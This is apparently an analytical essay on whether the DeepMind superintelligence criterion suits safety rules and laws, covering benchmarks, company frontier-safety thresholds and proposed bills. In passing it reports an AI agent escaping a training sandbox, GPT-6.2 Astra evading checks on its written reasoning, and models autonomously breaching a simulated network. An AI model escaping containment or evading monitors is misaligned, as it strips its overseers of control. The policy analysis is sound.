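People at OpenAI still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and the available tests suggest that AI is much weaker at this part of the work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people.

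Guessing would score 50% on average, and with only 92 pairs it would reach 60% about one time in twenty-five. Because 60% was the best score among several models, it is weak evidence of skill. Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026). Two scored near chance and one below it, so this kind of judgement had not visibly improved alongside mathematical and programming ability.

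The test measures agreement with experts, and a model with better judgement than theirs would also disagree with them sometimes. We can only learn over time which proposals were better. But a model that agrees with the experts no more often than chance is unlikely to be disagreeing because it saw something they missed.

A group would be harder to beat than the individuals in this study. If three people each agreed with the experts' verdict 77% of the time and made their mistakes independently, their majority vote would agree with it 87% of the time. The gain would be smaller for real experts, who share some of their mistakes. But the DeepMind group could also discuss each proposal or try it out.

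METR found similar weaknesses. Models failed to design useful evaluations and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reports. However, Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people's habits and organisations. The chasm comes partly from how developers train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. Rewarding them is easy when a program can check a proof or run code, but much harder when nobody will know for years whether a research direction was a good choice.

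Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports this explanation. It found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress may not have sped up similarly on work that is harder to verify.

The gap could narrow if developers find ways to check more kinds of work. Lean did this for mathematics, where a referee might otherwise need months to read a proof. An equivalent for a pension reform or a peace treaty is hard to imagine. Skill at checkable tasks may also carry over to other tasks, but the *TASTE* rerun provides little evidence of that so far.

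### A drug in clinical trials

Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, shows AI's progress in medicine. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein that the drug blocks and to design the molecule. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren et al., 2025) reports a trial of 71 patients. Over twelve weeks, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the group on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in the placebo group. The result is promising but uncertain, because each group had fewer than twenty people.

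On 9 September 2026, the first patient received the drug in a Phase 3 trial, the large test that normally comes before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well, according to *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026). The project began around 2019, so it would have taken ten or eleven years by then. That is about as long as the DeepMind group is given, and far more than a tenth of that time. Most of the delay comes from trials that no amount of intelligence can speed up.

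Approval would show that the drug is safe and effective enough to use, but not that 20,000 experts couldn't have found a better one. Human researchers have already developed several approved drugs for the same disease. Insilico's scientists also made and tested the molecule, so the drug is not the work of an AI system alone.

### Which parts of the criterion AI meets

No domain in the table meets every part of the criterion.

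| Domain | Better than the group's ten-year result | Reliable | Ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and theoretical computer science | Probably equal on some famous problems | No, with progress on about 9% of one large batch | Very probably, where it succeeds |
| Software and AI research | Not shown, since most projects are far too small | No, with many failures on tasks of a few hours | Plausibly, on well-specified jobs |
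| Judgement and open-ended work | No, and usually below individual experts | No | Fast, but with worse results |
| Drug development | Unknown until the trials end | Unknown | No |

AI comes closest to meeting the criterion on speed, followed by depth in mathematics, and is furthest from meeting it on coverage. A system that passed completely in mathematics and software would still fail the criterion if it couldn't match a good lawyer's judgement or run a hospital.

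The companies' unreleased systems may be ahead of this public record. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that AI companies have stronger internal models and estimates that they run them with about 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do. The DeepMind criterion sets no limit on cost, so results achieved with that much computing power count. They could plausibly change the verdict on depth in mathematics or software. More computing power is less likely to help where nobody can tell which of a model's many attempts is best.

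## Whether the threshold is useful for safety and law

As of 2026, no AI system clearly meets the DeepMind criterion in even one domain, but developers already consider some of their systems dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous abilities into two levels, High and Critical. It is meant to prevent severe harm, such as an attack that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

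### Danger below the bar

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra and its successor on its hardest simulated company network, which has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models compromised the network without human help in every completed run. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. AISI had reported only in April that a model had, for the first time, completed its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

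The test was easier than a real attack in some respects, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public versions should not perform as well, as AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also notes. But the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, so anyone who obtained the model without its safeguards could afford many attempts.

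These models are far from outperforming 20,000 experts working for ten years. But an attacker using them only has to get past the people who protect one network, usually a small team with other duties.

The DeepMind criterion is met even later because it requires success in virtually all domains. A system becomes dangerous as soon as it is good enough in one domain where it can do great harm. Suppose AI systems outperform the expert group in software in 2029, in biology in 2032 and in law in 2040. An evaluator using this criterion would announce superintelligence in 2040, eight years after AI became better at biology than an entire research field.

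Some failures of control have also involved AI systems well below the threshold. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it, and that OpenAI responded in September by pausing work on its strongest models.

### How quickly AI research could close the gap

A high bar might still give useful warning if AI approached it slowly. The worry is that AI will take over AI research and then improve too fast for anyone to respond. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre places the critical point where AI systems match human AI researchers at AI research, and thinks this runaway improvement has arguably begun. Matching humans in that one field is a far lower standard than the DeepMind criterion.

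Genewein and colleagues roughly estimate that "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms, grows tenfold a year. By their figures, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing each year, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on it, and better algorithms let the same hardware do about three times as much. Multiplying these gives 11.25, which they round down to ten.

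If AI made research on algorithms five times as fast and changed nothing else, the factor of 3 would become $3^5 = 243$, and effective compute would grow about 900-fold a year. One year would then bring as much growth as 2.8 years at the present rate. The overall speed-up would be much less than fivefold because chips and money would not grow any faster.

Growth could accelerate further if every improvement in AI also shortened the wait for the next one. In a simple version, the first doubling of capability takes 12 months, the second takes 6, the third takes 3, and so on. All the doublings together would take 24 months, and the time left after $n$ of them would be

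$$\frac{24}{2^n} \text{ months}$$

A threshold at the third doubling leaves three months before the formula's growth becomes infinite, while one at the tenth leaves 17 hours. No real process can follow the formula to that point. Genewein and colleagues call sustained growth of this kind a strong assumption and note that frictions usually slow it long before then. But they say nobody knows when those frictions will begin to slow automated AI research.

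The objection also applies in less extreme cases. If AI took a year to get from expert-level AI research to ASI, the criterion would still be a poor trigger for new laws, because legislatures often take longer than that to pass them.

### Why the definition was never meant as an alarm

Genewein and colleagues wrote their definition to discuss how AI might progress after AGI, and a rough threshold is enough for that. They use it for forecasting, which needs a distant target. A town that forecasts floods can define a severe flood by its peak height and still order an evacuation when an upstream gauge passes a much lower mark.

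The report recommends its own early gauge, which is how far AI has automated AI research. It describes tracking this as a modest measure that could have "disproportionate benefits" for forecasting AI progress and perhaps for steering it. Google DeepMind's separate safety rules also start to apply well below the level of ASI.

This is a good defence of the report, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to write its criterion into a rule. The 2010 cutoff for human technology is useful to forecasters because it keeps the target fixed. Someone who has to keep an AI system under control cares about what people can do with current tools. If better tools let people supervise more capable systems, a limit on AI can reasonably rise as the tools improve. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes Altman proposing such a limit.

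### Company thresholds for AI research

For AI research, companies already have thresholds that depend on sustained output instead of single tasks. A model reaches OpenAI's High level for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with the researchers' 2024 baseline. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model at this level it has released externally.

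OpenAI defines the Critical level as fully automated AI research and gives two signs of it. The early sign is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The late sign is producing a new generation of models "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", sustained for several months. OpenAI's example is getting from its model o1 to o3 in four weeks, which implies that this step took about twenty weeks in 2024. If a model reaches this level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

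The late sign has the same weakness as the DeepMind criterion, though on a smaller scale. If "several months" means four, OpenAI would have made 20 months of progress at the 2024 pace before the threshold applied, enough for about four generations of models.

The early sign should prevent this, but it is too vague to do so reliably. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that AI is already superhuman at some narrow parts of research, so it is unclear what more a "superhuman research-scientist" would have to do. It also objects that OpenAI decides for itself whether a model has crossed the line. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leadership can reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. When OpenAI assessed GPT-5.5, outside organisations tested its biological and cyber abilities, but none tested self-improvement.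 METR's assessment of research at Anthropic shows that outside evaluation is possible, although Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set its higher AI research threshold at two years of average 2018–2024 progress in a single year, measured by effective compute. Anthropic estimated past growth at about 35-fold a year, so reaching the threshold would require roughly 1,000-fold growth in one year. This figure depends heavily on the estimate of past growth. At the 11.25-fold annual rate from the DeepMind report, 1,000-fold growth would equal almost three years of past progress instead of two.

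The version Anthropic adopted in February 2026 also compares AI with groups. It describes a risk from systems that can fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons development, energy and AI.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has two levels for AI research. A model reaches the first if people have used it to accelerate AI progress substantially beyond historical rates. A version from early 2025 gave twice the 2020–2024 rate as an example. A model reaches the second if it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same total cost. The company plans to use early-warning tests meant to flag a model before it reaches either level.

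| Company | Speed-up | Human group | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025) | Five times the 2024 pace, for several months | None | Time between model generations |
| Anthropic (2025 and 2026) | Twice the 2018–2024 pace, over a year | Large, top-tier research teams | Growth in effective compute |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Substantial, for example twice the 2020–2024 pace | Any Google team that improves AI | Early-warning tests |

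METR estimates that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before, which is close to the lower figures in the table. But the estimate uses a more recent period for comparison, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold.

To work five times faster by hiring alone, a company with 2,000 researchers would need about 17,000 in total if $\lambda$, the exponent for how well extra people's work adds up, is 0.75, and 50,000 if it is 0.5. OpenAI's Critical level therefore roughly corresponds to a group as large as the one in the DeepMind criterion. But the comparison covers only one field and a few months. In four months, that many people would do between 5,700 and 17,000 expert-years of work, at most a twelfth of the DeepMind group's 200,000.

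Companies often revise these rules, partly in response to events. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August, after Astra neared the Critical level for cybersecurity. In November, OpenAI still assessed GPT-6.2 Astra by the High and Critical levels.

Anthropic has added a rule that needs no capability threshold. Landymore reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. If a model generation took twenty weeks, as in OpenAI's example for 2024, the wait would make it 10% longer. A four-week generation would become 50% longer, reducing a fivefold speed-up to about 3.3-fold. The rule therefore slows development most when development is fastest. Its effect would be smaller in practice because researchers can keep using the previous model during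 the wait.

### Definitions written for bans and laws

A law that bans superintelligence has to work before anyone has built it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Aguirre co-founded, published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. It describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

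"All humans" could mean every individual or everyone working together. The statement resembles the AI Futures Project's definition on the first reading and Ngo's comparison with eight billion people on the second. People can sign a petition without choosing between these readings, but a court would have to choose, since a company could build something better than every individual and argue that humanity as a whole was still ahead.

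In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft international agreement that defines ASI as an AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, rather than by comparison with large groups of experts. This definition describes the danger directly, but no inspector could safely test whether a system meets it. The draft therefore relies on limits that inspectors can check. It would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations, monitor smaller runs down to $10^{22}$, and restrict research that could make powerful AI possible with less computing.

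In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Their bill defines superintelligence by a combination of three features:

- It can operate autonomously and effectively "for long stretches of time" in open-ended environments.
- It matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
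- It could modify itself in ways that might plausibly escape human control.

The second feature alone is close to what most authors call AGI. The bill defines superintelligence by adding autonomy and self-modification to that feature, so a system could qualify without outperforming even one top expert. An AI that outperformed every expert group but ran for only a minute at a time would not qualify. The definition is therefore unsuitable for ranking systems by ability, but sensible for a law about control.

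The bill would also apply before any system met this definition. It would require developers to submit any model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations to a testing programme at the Department of Energy before deployment. The department would use the definition of superintelligence for planning, and would propose measures to Congress in case such a system seemed likely to arise.

| Text | Compares AI with | Long autonomous operation | Usable before the system exists |
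|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind criterion | Tens of thousands of experts | Not stated, though the tasks would take people ten years | No |
| Statement on Superintelligence | "All humans", individually or together | Not mentioned | Not without a further test |
| MIRI draft agreement | No group, but it must be able to defeat humanity | Not mentioned, though destroying humanity would probably require it | The definition, no; the computing limit, yes |
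| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Humans in general | Required | The definition, partly; the computing limit, yes |

The regulator could apply the Hawley-Blumenthal definition partly because developers can test autonomy and self-modification on weaker models first, whereas there is no comparable smaller-scale test for the destruction of humanity.

Legislators also need to define "superintelligence" because President Trump has wanted since September 2026 to call all artificial intelligence "super intelligence". Sammons (2026) criticises this as a misunderstanding of the technology in *No, It's Not "Super Intelligence"*.

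### Computing power and prediction as proxies

Both the treaty and the bill use training compute, the number of operations it takes to train a model, as a proxy for capability. A developer has to plan this number before a large training run, so a regulator can ask for it before the model exists. Aguirre adds that only a handful of companies make specialised AI chips, so governments could enforce limits through the supply chain and security features in the chips.

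Existing laws work in a similar way. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$. Neither law has to define superintelligence. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its safety practices align with both laws' requirements.

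The main weakness of a fixed limit is that algorithms improve. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the computing needed for a given result falls by a factor of three to six each year. A model that takes $10^{26}$ operations to train today would take fewer than $10^{24}$ after 4.2 years at the slower rate, or 2.6 years at the faster one. Even the limit in MIRI's draft, which is a hundred times lower than the one in the Senate bill, would then permit it. The draft therefore also restricts research, although this is much harder for inspectors to monitor than the number of chips.

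Training compute also doesn't reflect how many copies of a model its owner runs. The same training run can supply one expert-level copy or twenty thousand, but only the twenty thousand could begin to compete with the DeepMind group. Aguirre would therefore limit the computing used to operate AI as well as to train it. For anyone worried about collectives, the limit on operation is probably more important, because it restricts both the number of copies and their speed.

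OpenAI prefers a different proxy. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Brockman wrote with the company in November 2026, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin reports that OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which reflects how accurately a model predicts text. The company considers this the "closest approximation of model IQ" that it has. For a text of $N$ words,

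$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. (In practice, models predict tokens instead of whole words.) If the model gave every correct word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity would be 10, and lower scores are better. This is closely related to the compression tests in the DeepMind report, because a model with a perplexity of 10 can store the text in about 3.3 bits per word.

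Perplexity has advantages for a regulator. Developers can measure it during training, nobody has to grade the answers, and an inspector could repeat the measurement on secret texts. But it is hard to see how it would set a limit "relative to people". Experiments published in 2022 found that people were worse at predicting the next word than even a small version of GPT-3, so by this measure AI overtook people years ago. Perplexity is also the same for one copy of a model as for a million. And it may not reflect what a model learns in later training, when developers reward the model for completing tasks instead of predicting text.

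The proposal leaves the most important choices open. Constantin notes that it doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, concludes that the proposal is an elaborate way of setting no limits at all. That is somewhat harsh, because OpenAI says the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This condition could soon matter. According to Mowshowitz's summary of OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading some checks on its written reasoning.

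### Power and access

Some critics think capability is the wrong thing to regulate. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's effects depend on its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings, and not on its intelligence. A mediocre program that controls a city's water supply has much more power than an ASI that can only send proofs to a mathematician.

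The AISI test is a small example of this. OpenAI's customers use the same models, but the models in the test had no cyber safeguards and received extra access by mistake. Regulators can restrict such access without deciding whether a system is superintelligent, for instance by requiring a person to approve changes to critical machinery. They can also apply such a requirement to existing systems immediately.

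Capability still affects how well such restrictions work. A password keeps out a weak program, but Astra may find an unknown flaw and get in without it. A capable system might also persuade people to give it more access, or become so useful that its owner chooses to give it more. These restrictions therefore become less reliable as AI improves, and regulators need some measure of capability to know when to strengthen them.

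Aguirre takes both into account. He would apply the strictest liability to systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence, and give more limited and controllable tools a safe harbour from it. But he also expects powerful AI to concentrate wealth and control in a few giant companies, even if every system reliably does what its owner wants. A capability threshold can't detect this harm. If one company runs a million obedient copies of a merely competent AI, each copy could pass every safety test while the company gained more power than any of its competitors or the government that regulates it.
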